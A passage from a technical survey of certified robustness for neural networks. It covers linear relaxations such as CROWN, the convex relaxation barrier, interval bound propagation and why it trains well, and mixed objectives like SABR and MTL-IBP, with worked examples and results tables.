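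A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the best final bound. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that for a single layer whose inputs range over a box, the best slopes give the exact minimum. Any remaining error comes from the box, which contains combinations of values that no real input can produce.

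Even with better linear bounds, the certified radii for ordinary networks remained very small. CROWN's average ℓ∞ radius on the CIFAR-10 network was 0.0017, less than half the smallest step between pixel values in an 8-bit image.

For a network with m layers of n units each, the computation CROWN requires grows as m²n³ because it passes linear bounds back to the input from every hidden layer, which makes training slow. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a faster hybrid, CROWN-IBP, which takes the ranges of the hidden units from interval bounds and uses CROWN only for the final output. During training, it gradually shifts to interval bounds for the output as well. Loss fusion reduces the computation further by bounding the loss directly, which avoids a separate calculation for each margin.

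### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

All the linear methods above use the triangle relaxation or a looser one. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) puts them into one framework and examines how much better lines could improve them. The triangle is the tightest convex set around a single ReLU, so none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the full linear program, which uses the triangle for every ReLU. The paper also proves that working with dual problems doesn't help, since even the Lagrangian dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives the same value as the best relaxation of this kind.

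In the example network the limit is 1/3. The linear program reaches it at the input (0.75, −0.75), where the first hidden unit is 0 and the true value of the second is 1.5. The triangle allows the second unit to be as large as 5/3, whatever slopes are chosen.

To test how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the full linear program for various networks, including separate programs for the range of each hidden unit. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows error rates on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The exact solver had an hour per problem and sometimes ran out of time, so its error rate is known only to within a range.

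| Training | ε | Error under attack | Exact solver | Best linear program | Wong and Kolter's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Certified loss | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, the true error is at most 34.4%, so at least 27 points of the linear program's 61.6% bound come from the relaxation itself. Solving the linear program exactly lowers the error bound by only about 10 points compared with the fast bound. For the network trained with Wong and Kolter's loss, the linear program's bound is within 3 points of the exact error.

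The barrier therefore matters a great deal when verifying an arbitrary network, but much less when the network was trained on the same relaxation. Salman and colleagues note that a training method could still produce networks on which the relaxation is accurate.

### Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

The triangle relaxation uses only the range of the ReLU's input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses all the values that add up to z. It describes the smallest convex set containing the graph of ReLU(⟨w, x⟩ + b) when each entry of x has its own range. The description can need exponentially many inequalities, but an algorithm can find the one that a given point violates most in linear time, so it can add inequalities as needed.

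This removes all the slack in the example network. At a budget of 0.75, x1 lies in [0.25, 1.75] and x2 in [−0.75, 0.75]. One of the new inequalities for the second hidden unit is

h2 ≤ (x1 − 0.25) + (2/3)(0.75 − x2).

This bound holds at all four corners of the box and, because a ReLU of a linear function is convex, everywhere else in the box. Combining this bound with h1 ≥ x1 + x2 gives a margin of at least 1.75 + (5/3)x2. Since x2 ≥ −0.75, the margin is at least 0.5, which is its exact minimum over the box.

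On a set of standard test networks, their fast algorithm certified more images than the full linear program with triangle relaxations, which certifies as many images as any method within the barrier can.

Another way past the barrier is to relax several neurons in a layer jointly. This takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes doing it only for a small subset of neurons chosen by a heuristic.

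Joint constraints are especially useful against ℓ2 adversaries. The corners of a box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so a separate range for each neuron includes many points the adversary can't reach. SDP-CROWN, from 2025, keeps an ellipsoid alongside the box and derives its linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation. Its ellipsoids have to line up with the coordinate axes, but a weight matrix usually tilts them. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape and report improvements in verified accuracy of 17% to 57.5% on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that were not trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

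### What networks can express under a relaxation

If training can adapt a network to its relaxation, the relaxation's limits matter only if there are useful functions that no network can compute with exact bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that, even for a function as simple as max(x, y), no finite ReLU network has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs.

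The obvious network for this function is y + ReLU(x − y). With x and y between 0 and 1, the input to the ReLU lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the function never exceeds 1. According to Baader and colleagues, rearranging the network cannot make the bounds exact on every box.

Any monotone piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by some network for which interval bounds are exact, but this is not true of every convex one. Two tighter relaxations, CROWN with a fixed lower slope and the triangle, can also be exact for some network computing any convex one, and the triangle is exact for exponentially more of these networks. Baader and colleagues take this as a sign that training with tighter relaxations could give better networks if the optimisation problems were solved.

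The impossibility result applies only to exact bounds, which limits its practical significance. As Baader and colleagues also note, earlier work had shown that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen tolerance, some network approximates the function so well that even its interval bounds are within that tolerance. The impossibility result therefore doesn't explain by itself why certified networks lose so much accuracy, though such a network might be impractically large or hard to find by training.

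Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) showed in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint relaxations remove the limit for the maximum. A relaxation that considers the ReLU together with y adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and adding y to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. More generally, for every piecewise linear function and every input region with flat sides, some network computes the function and has exact bounds under the tightest relaxation of whole layers.

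The proof appends layers that clip the output to its exact range, so using it to build such networks would require already knowing that range. For a given network, even the tightest relaxation of whole layers can fail. In one of their examples, the first layers map a square of inputs to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that reach (2, 0) and (0, 2). The later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on this shape. But a convex relaxation must also include the space between the spikes, which contains the point (1, 1), where the function is 0. Scaling up the last layer's weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several layers jointly doesn't help in general, unless the relaxation covers the entire network.

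A complete verifier therefore has to split the problem into cases as well. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightest layerwise relaxation needs no more cases than a single-neuron one in the worst case, and can need exponentially fewer. They also suggest training on multi-neuron relaxations, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that training with linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with interval bounds, even though interval bounds are much looser. In the example network at a budget of 0.75, interval bounds prove only that the margin is at least −0.5, so they fail to certify an input that every method in this section certifies. Yet De Palma describes interval bounds as the usual choice for computing the bounds in certified training, with the tighter relaxations reserved for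 verifying the finished network.

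## Interval bounds and why looser bounds often train better networks

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes less computation than the other common ways to bound a network's output, but its bounds are usually the loosest. It computes only a lower and an upper limit for each unit, one layer at a time. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks on these bounds and, on most benchmarks, certified more images than earlier methods that used much tighter bounds.

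### The rules and their cost

It is convenient to describe each range by its centre μ and radius r, so that the limits are μ − r and μ + r. For an ℓ∞ budget, the input has centre x and radius ε in every coordinate. An affine layer, which computes Wz + b, changes these to

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because the largest output comes from raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one. For an increasing activation function σ, such as ReLU or tanh, the new limits are σ(μ − r) and σ(μ + r). For other norms only the first layer differs, where Hölder's inequality gives each unit the radius ε‖w‖_q.

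Bounding an affine layer's outputs takes two matrix multiplications, so bounding a whole network takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven attack steps. Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes per epoch, even when sped up with random projections.

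Here are the intervals for the example network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.75:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| x1 + x2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| x1 − x2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| h1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| h2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| margin, 2 + h1 − h2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The IBP lower bound on the margin is −0.5, so it does not prove robustness, even though the true minimum margin is 0.5. The certified loss is 0.97, about twice the true worst-case loss of 0.47.

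To reach −0.5, the adversary would have to set h1 to 0 and h2 to 2.5 at once, but the first requires a low x1 and the second requires x1 = 1.75. Although each unit's range is correct, the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same inputs. This omission accounts for all the error when ε is at most 0.5, because both units are then always on, so the ReLUs have no effect and the linear bounds of the previous section are exact. IBP still gives 2 − 4ε instead of the true 2 − 2ε, and its certified radius is 0.5, half the exact radius.

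For two affine layers in a row, the exact radius of the output is |W2W1| r, while IBP gives |W2||W1| r. In the example, W2 = (1, −1) for the margin, so W2W1 = (0, 2) but |W2||W1| = (2, 2). The two radii agree whenever the terms summed in each entry of W2W1 have the same sign, because then nothing cancels.

A different network can therefore make the same decisions and have exact interval bounds. One such network has a single hidden unit h = ReLU(x2 + 1), with logit 2h for class A and 0 for class B. Its margin is 2 + 2x2 wherever h is active, which matches the original network's margin wherever both of that network's hidden units are active. At ε = 0.75, IBP gives a smallest margin of 0.5, and the certified radius is 1. If training can find networks like this one, it need not matter that interval bounds are loose on networks like the original.

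### Gowal and colleagues' training recipe

According to *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), Mirman and colleagues were the first to train a network on interval bounds, and Gowal and colleagues made the method effective. Gowal and colleagues achieved part of the improvement by bounding the margin between two classes directly from the last hidden layer, using the difference between the classes' weights, instead of bounding the two logits separately and subtracting. Anything that raises both logits equally then cancels, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's bound.

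The training loss mixes the clean loss with the certified loss of the previous section:

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss at budget ε.

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and on MNIST this phase lasts 2,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, ε rises steadily to its final value while κ falls to 0.5 or 0, whichever works better. The final ε is often larger than the one used for testing, for example 0.4 instead of 0.3 on MNIST. CIFAR-10 needed a much slower schedule, with 50,000 steps of increasing ε and 3,200 epochs in total.

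The gradual increase in ε was essential. Without it, no network in an MNIST test with ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is the accuracy of labeling every digit a 1.

Shi and colleagues explain why training is so fragile at the start. Standard initialisation gives a layer with n inputs random weights of size around 1/√n. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the signal keeps roughly the same size from layer to layer. Interval widths are sums of absolute values, in which nothing cancels. An affine layer multiplies the average width by n times the average absolute weight, and the ReLU then halves it, which gives a growth factor of

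(n/2) E|w|.

This grows like √n. Under the common Xavier initialisation it is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. A few such layers make the certified loss very large unless ε is small, and the quickest way to reduce it is to shrink the weights, as with Peck and colleagues' bound. Starting with a small ε lets the network learn to classify before it tightens its bounds.

The other parts of the recipe helped less. Using both cross-entropy and a merged last layer raised the median certified accuracy from 69.9% to 75.1% for a small network at ε = 0.4, and from 81.7% to 83.7% for a large one.

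After training, an exact solver certified the best IBP network on 91.95% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3, compared with 73.08% for Wong and Kolter's method. Part of this advantage came from network size, because Wong and Kolter's method was too slow for the largest architecture, but IBP also did better when the architectures were the same. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, both methods reached about 50%, and the best published result for Wong and Kolter's method was higher.

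### CROWN-IBP and shorter schedules

If intervals are worst at the start of training, tighter bounds may be most useful there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced CROWN-IBP, the hybrid from the previous section that uses CROWN only for the final output. Its loss uses a mixture of two lower bounds on each margin,

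(1 − β) × interval bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound,

which is itself a valid lower bound. In most runs β falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises, so training ends on intervals alone. The CROWN part costs only about one ordinary pass per class.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues certified 33.1% of images with CROWN-IBP and 29.2% with the best of their own IBP runs. On MNIST at 0.3, the figures were 93.0% and 91.5%. They also trained many smaller architectures with schedules of different lengths. IBP without any clean loss failed to converge on some of them when the schedule was short, while CROWN-IBP did better at every length. At the small budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, they kept β at 1 throughout, so the tighter bound gave the better result there without a switch to interval bounds.

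Shi and colleagues address the instability directly by drawing the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor exactly 1. They also noticed that IBP training tends to switch units off permanently. Such a unit outputs the interval [0, 0], which adds no width to later layers, so the certified loss favours dead units even when the classifier could use them. To counter this, they put batch normalisation after every affine layer, which centres the ranges near zero. While ε is rising, they also add penalties on wide bounds and unbalanced units.

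These changes brought certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 35.0% after 160 epochs, where an earlier variant of CROWN-IBP had needed 2,000. How much the initialisation contributes is unclear, because the analysis leaves out batch normalisation, which rescales every layer anyway. The paper acknowledges this but reports that the initialisation still had some effect.

### The paradox of certified training

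*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) compared five relaxations under the same conditions, using each both to train a network and to certify it. It measured tightness by the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for one ordinary MNIST network, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

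| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss has jumps? | Sensitive to weights? | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β fixed at 1 | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP, the loosest relaxation, gave the best results on both datasets. Across six combinations of dataset and architecture, a tighter relaxation beat it only once, when CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% on Fashion-MNIST and IBP certified 40.4%.

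The second row is the most puzzling because training with hBox gave a worse network than training with IBP. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons but keeps exact linear expressions for everything else, so with the same weights it certifies every image that IBP does. The best weights for hBox must then be at least as good as the best weights for IBP, so gradient descent must have failed to find them.

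This argument does not extend to CROWN, whose bounds are usually but not always tighter than interval bounds. An example from Jovanović and colleagues shows why. A network has one input x between −1 and 1, one hidden unit h = ReLU(x + w) and the output h + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1, which interval bounds give exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line. When w is negative, the line has slope 0 and the bound is also 1. When w is positive, the line has slope 1, which allows h to be negative, and the bound drops to w.

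### Jumps and sensitivity

The same example shows discontinuity, the first of two properties that Jovanović and colleagues blame for the paradox. As w passes zero from below, CROWN's bound falls abruptly from 1 to 0. Suppose we are training to raise the bound and have reached w = 0.05. The gradient is positive, so the optimiser increases w, and the bound climbs slowly from 0.05. A small decrease in w to below zero would have raised the bound to 1, but the gradient at w = 0.05 doesn't reflect that jump. hBox's bound has similar jumps where a unit changes from unstable to always on. The bounds from IBP and from Wong and Kolter's relaxation are continuous in the weights.

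The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. If we move the first layer's weights a distance t along the gradient, the interval bounds are piecewise linear in t. The linear relaxations contain the slope u/(u − l), a ratio of two quantities that both depend on t, and every later layer combines many such ratios. With two hidden layers of 100 units each, their bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. However, this degree is only an upper limit, and it does not measure the size of the coefficients.

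Measurements on real networks were consistent with this. hBox had most of its jumps early in training, when many units were changing state, and CROWN had more of them later. Repeating part of the comparison with other initialisations, optimisers and learning rates did not change the conclusion.

The two properties are consistent with IBP ranking first, since it is the only relaxation in the table with neither flaw. They explain the order of the others much less well. CROWN-IBP has both flaws but did better on both datasets than Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which has one.

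To test jumps more directly, Jovanović and colleagues made IBP worse on purpose. One version widens every interval by a constant ω on each side before each ReLU. Another widens it by a varying amount between 0 and ω, which follows a sawtooth with F jumps per unit of change in the limit. The sawtooth version is always at least as tight as the constant one, but it is discontinuous. These are the certified accuracies on MNIST:

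| Widening | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| Sawtooth, F = 1 | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| Sawtooth, F = 100 | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Sawtooth, F = 1,000 | 57.0% | 11.3% |

Tighter bounds gave better results when there were few jumps, but with many jumps training collapsed, even though the bounds were tighter than in the first row. This is decent evidence that a tighter loss can be harder to train on, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the jumps. Between two jumps, the sawtooth also multiplies the slope of each limit by 1 + ωF, which is 2,001 in the worst case, so the inflated gradients may have contributed to the collapse.

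None of the attempts to repair the tighter relaxations produced one that beat IBP. Removing the jumps from CROWN, for example, loosened its bounds, and the modified version trained worse networks than CROWN itself.

### Smoothness, and smoothing the loss

Lee and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2021, based on the smoothness of the loss surface. A gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so if the gradient changes quickly, the loss after an ordinary step can differ from the gradient-based estimate.

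A single unstable neuron whose input range has width w and centre s gives some idea of the difference between the triangle relaxation and interval bounds. At zero, the upper line of the triangle exceeds the ReLU by w/4 − s²/w. The curvature of this gap in s has magnitude 2/w, so the gap changes more sharply when s shifts if the range is narrow. The interval limits are linear in s, except for a kink where a limit crosses zero.

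Jovanović and colleagues object that Lee and colleagues' theory assumes a Lipschitz continuous loss, which excludes hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP. This limits what the theory proves, but the two accounts seem complementary, since a discontinuity is an extreme failure of smoothness.

If the loss surface is the problem, smoothing it should improve training with tighter relaxations. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the loss by averaging it over random Gaussian changes to the network's parameters. In the CROWN example, averaging over nearby values of w turns the drop at zero into a continuous slope, so the gradient at w = 0.05 reflects the higher bound on the other side. The paper reports that smoothing makes training with tight relaxations workable, which supports the view that they had performed poorly because their loss was hard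 to optimise.

Smoothing has not replaced intervals in practice. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, mentions this work but concludes that the least precise relaxation is still the most effective for training. Computation time is a likely obstacle, because estimating the average by sampling requires evaluating an already slow bound several times.

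### Networks that make intervals nearly exact

So far this explains why tighter relaxations do badly, but not why intervals do so well. A bound that loses half the certified radius on a two-unit network should be hopeless on one with thousands of units. Gowal and colleagues found that it was not, at least for networks trained on it. They compared the certified accuracy from intervals alone with that from an exact solver:

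| Dataset and ε | Intervals | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 84.99% | 85.12% |
| Street-view house numbers (SVHN), 0.01 | 60.65% | 62.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |

The solver had a time limit, so the true figures could be slightly higher. Still, at the larger MNIST budgets, a better verifier could add almost nothing to them. The largest gap is on CIFAR-10 at the small budget, which is also where IBP training had no advantage over Wong and Kolter's method.

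The adaptation is specific to intervals. Zhang and colleagues took a network trained with IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and certified it in three ways. Intervals certified 89.3% of the images, CROWN 34.7% and Wong and Kolter's relaxation 2.2%. The order is the reverse of the usual one. The one-unit example shows how this can happen, since a single sloping lower line allows negative outputs that intervals exclude. (The full linear program keeps both lower sides of the triangle, so it is never worse than intervals.)

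Mao and others traced the effect to the network's weights, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They measured propagation tightness, roughly how close interval bounds come to the exact ranges, and showed that IBP training improves it while training methods without IBP do not. For affine layers, tighter propagation means weights with less cancellation in the product W2W1. The one-unit rewrite of the example network is an extreme case, raising the ratio of exact to interval radius from 1/2 to 1. Depth makes the adaptation harder because the interval error grows exponentially with the number of layers, as *CTBENCH* notes. IBP has worked better with wider networks than with deeper ones.

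Networks adapt during training to the bound in their loss, which explains why intervals need not do much worse than tighter relaxations once the network is trained. Adaptation alone doesn't explain why the tighter relaxations do worse. Networks trained on Wong and Kolter's loss adapt to that bound too, as shown by Salman and colleagues' comparison with an exact solver, described in the previous section. The tighter relaxations fall behind because their losses are harder to optimise.

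A third possible factor is over-regularisation. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the linear relaxation forces the network's weights to be smaller than good classification requires. They tracked the size of one layer's weights in a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. With a linear relaxation, the weights grew until ε reached about 0.2, then began to shrink as certified accuracy started to fall. With CROWN-IBP, they kept growing. This evidence comes from only one network, and small weights could equally be a symptom of a stuck optimiser.

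### What intervals can certify in principle

Interval-certifiable networks can be accurate even though IBP restricts the weights so much. The 2020 approximation theorem of Baader and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, shows that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network has interval bounds as accurate as we like.

The function |x| shows how this is possible. The obvious network for it computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −t and t, each term can reach t, so intervals give an upper bound of 2t, although the true maximum is t. The bound is loose because intervals bound each term separately, while the two terms are never both positive.

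Now cut the function into horizontal slices of height d and compute slice k (starting from k = 0) as

min(d, ReLU(x − kd) + ReLU(−x − kd)).

The slices add up to |x|. Any slice entirely below the true maximum reaches its full value of d, and the cap at d stops interval bounds from counting it twice. Interval bounds correctly give zero for any slice above the maximum. They can be wrong only for the slice that contains the maximum, by at most d/2. With 100 slices on the region from −1 to 1, the error is at most 0.005, but the network needs 300 ReLUs instead of two.

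As the previous section described, for some convex functions no network has interval bounds that are exact on every box. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) also cites a proof by Mirman and colleagues that certifying robustness with intervals has fundamental limits.

Jovanović and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the certified accuracy of IBP-trained networks is far below its theoretical limit. That seems right, though the |x| example suggests that approaching the limit could require a very large network.

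### The cost in clean accuracy

The restriction on the weights greatly reduces accuracy in networks of the sizes people train. The table compares ordinary networks with Gowal and colleagues' IBP networks. The ImageNet pictures are reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary training, clean | IBP, clean | IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 92.0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 94.9% | 85.2% | 62.4% |
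| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.3% | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 51.2% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

The ImageNet result was the first certified accuracy on that dataset above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The network misclassified 84% of unperturbed images. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters in their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were extremely sparse, and took this as a sign that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can learn.

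Increasing the weight κ on the clean loss can recover some clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues trained one CROWN-IBP network with no clean loss and another that ended training with half the weight on the clean loss. The second had 8.6 points more clean accuracy and only 2.6 points less certified accuracy.

Better tuning has not eliminated IBP's loss of clean accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, a carefully tuned IBP network had 48.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while ordinary training of the same architecture gave 91.3%. The IBP network's certified accuracy was 35.28% and its accuracy under attack was 35.48%, so even a perfect verifier could raise the certified figure by only 0.2 points. Adversarial training with the same architecture and budget kept 78.7% clean accuracy, with 35.9% under attack, so most of the loss seems to come from training the network to suit the intervals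 rather than from making it robust.

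## Objectives that mix bounds with attacks

A complete verifier can handle some unstable neurons, so a network can be provably robust even if its interval bounds are looser than IBP training would make them. The strongest recent objectives at small perturbation budgets therefore mix the certified loss with the loss at an attacked input. The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

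An unsound training loss does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network, and its proof holds however the weights were chosen. But a low training loss is no longer proof of robustness. Unlike a sound certified loss, an unsound loss can be below log 2 at a training image where the network is not robust.

### SABR

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which applies interval bounds only to a small box around a point that an attack has found. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the size of the box. For each training image x:

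1. Run projected gradient descent within the budget ε to find a point x_adv with a high loss.
2. Move x_adv to the nearest point x′ whose distance from x is at most (1 − λ)ε. A box of radius λε around x′ then fits inside the perturbation budget.
3. Pass this small box through the network with IBP and compute the certified loss from the resulting margins.

Write μ_k(c, r) for the interval lower bound on the margin over class k, taken over a box with centre c and radius r. The SABR loss is

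log(1 + Σ exp(−μ_k(x′, λε))).

At λ = 0, the box shrinks to the point x_adv, so the method is adversarial training. At λ = 1, the box is centred at x and fills the whole budget, so the method is pure IBP.

In the example network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.75, the true smallest margin is 0.5, and the IBP lower bound is −0.5. An attack that follows the gradient reaches (1, −0.75), where the margin is smallest. With λ = 0.1, the box has radius 0.075 and centre (1, −0.675), and the interval bound on the margin is 0.35. The loss is 0.53, a little above the true worst-case loss of 0.47 and far below the IBP loss of 0.97. If the attack had stopped early at (1, −0.3), the bound would be 1.1 and the loss 0.29, below the true worst-case loss.

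Shrinking the box often reduces the interval error more than proportionally. For example, if the range of inputs to a ReLU is centred at −1, the unit outputs zero and adds no width to later layers until the radius of that range exceeds 1. Müller and colleagues found that trained networks have more units with negative inputs than with positive ones, and proved that the average output width of a ReLU layer then grows faster than linearly with its input width.

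On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, reached 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for IBP. At 8/255 the improvement over IBP was much smaller, from 48.9% to 52.4% clean and from 35.0% to 35.1% certified. Two earlier methods that combined attacks with relaxations, COLT and IBP-R, had come within about two points of SABR at 2/255, but certified only about 28% at 8/255.

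SABR constrains hidden units less than IBP does. Over the whole budget of 2/255, interval bounds left 1.2% of hidden units unstable in an IBP network, 3.7% in a SABR network and 65.5% in an adversarially trained one. The SABR network still has few enough unstable units for a complete verifier to handle on most images.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), the study of propagation tightness mentioned in the previous section, provides a more direct measurement, using small CIFAR-10 networks trained with many combinations of ε and λ. Propagation tightness depended mainly on λε, the size of the box propagated through the network during training, and much less on ε. The study concludes that provable robustness generally does not require the very high tightness that IBP produces.

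### MTL-IBP and the family of expressive losses

A simpler mixture also works. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, take a weighted sum of the two losses and call it MTL-IBP, after multi-task learning:

(1 − α) × loss at x_adv + α × IBP loss.

As the weight α (unrelated to the slopes of the linear relaxations) goes from 0 to 1, the objective changes from adversarial training to pure IBP. A variant called CC-IBP mixes the margins instead of the losses, putting (1 − α) m_k(x_adv) + α μ_k(x, ε) into the cross-entropy formula. Another variant, Exp-IBP, mixes the logarithms of the losses, so its objective is the adversarial loss to the power 1 − α times the IBP loss to the power α.

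They call a family of losses expressive if it equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the certified loss at α = 1, and rises continuously between the two as α increases. SABR meets this definition too, with λ in the role of α. Here are the four losses for the example network at ε = 0.75, assuming that the attack finds the worst point:

| α (or λ) | SABR | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
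| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The best weight depends strongly on the budget. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues used a weight of α = 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255. Such a small weight can still matter, because interval bounds on these networks may be extremely loose. If the interval bound on a margin is −500, the IBP loss is about 500, and a weight of 0.004 adds 2 to the objective. At 2/255, De Palma and colleagues also ran the attack with a larger budget of 4.2/255, so the adversarial loss was no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss at 2/255.

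The attack is essential at the small budget. Replacing x_adv with the clean image and raising α to compensate lowered CC-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 63.8% to 38.8%. A single-step attack reached 62.9%, almost as good as an eight-step one. At 8/255, removing the attack lowered certified accuracy by only two points and raised clean accuracy by four.

The choice of formula seems to matter much less. De Palma and colleagues tuned three of the losses, SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP, by the same procedure on held-out images. On the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, all three had 79.2% to 80.0% clean accuracy and 63.3% to 63.7% certified accuracy. They take this as evidence that expressivity itself is what matters. A later comparison by De Palma partly supports this. In that comparison, IBP-R, which is not expressive, certified 60.8%, while the three expressive losses certified 63.2% to 63.5% with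 about the same clean accuracy. The difference is real but hardly enough to show that a good objective must be expressive.

The training procedure can matter more than the loss function. Fan and Li had earlier used the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.5 as a baseline, and interval bounds certified 26.2% of images at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues got 34.6% with the same loss and verifier. They attribute the difference to Fan and Li's stage-by-stage training and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and regularisation.

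### Is a more accurate loss a better one?

Müller and colleagues argued that SABR succeeds because its small box approximates the worst-case loss well. TAPS pursues the same goal and, according to *TAPS* (2023), approximates that loss much more precisely than earlier methods. It divides the network in two, computes interval bounds for the first part, and then runs an attack on the second part inside the resulting box of hidden values. The intervals overstate what the adversary can do and the attack understates it, so the two errors partly cancel. A rule called the gradient connector passes gradients from the attacked hidden point back to the limits of the box, so both parts can train together. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole budget.

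De Palma and colleagues tested whether these objectives work because they approximate the worst-case loss accurately. They estimated the worst-case loss on 100 validation images by running a complete verifier for 15 seconds on each margin, and compared the estimate with the training loss for different values of α. For CC-IBP at 2/255, the training loss matched the estimate best at α = 0.003, which gave 81.9% clean and 61.1% certified accuracy on the test set. At α = 0.01 the training loss exceeded the estimate, but the network had 80.0% clean and 63.7% certified accuracy, a slightly higher total. For SABR, the more accurate loss lowered certified accuracy by 3.3 points and raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

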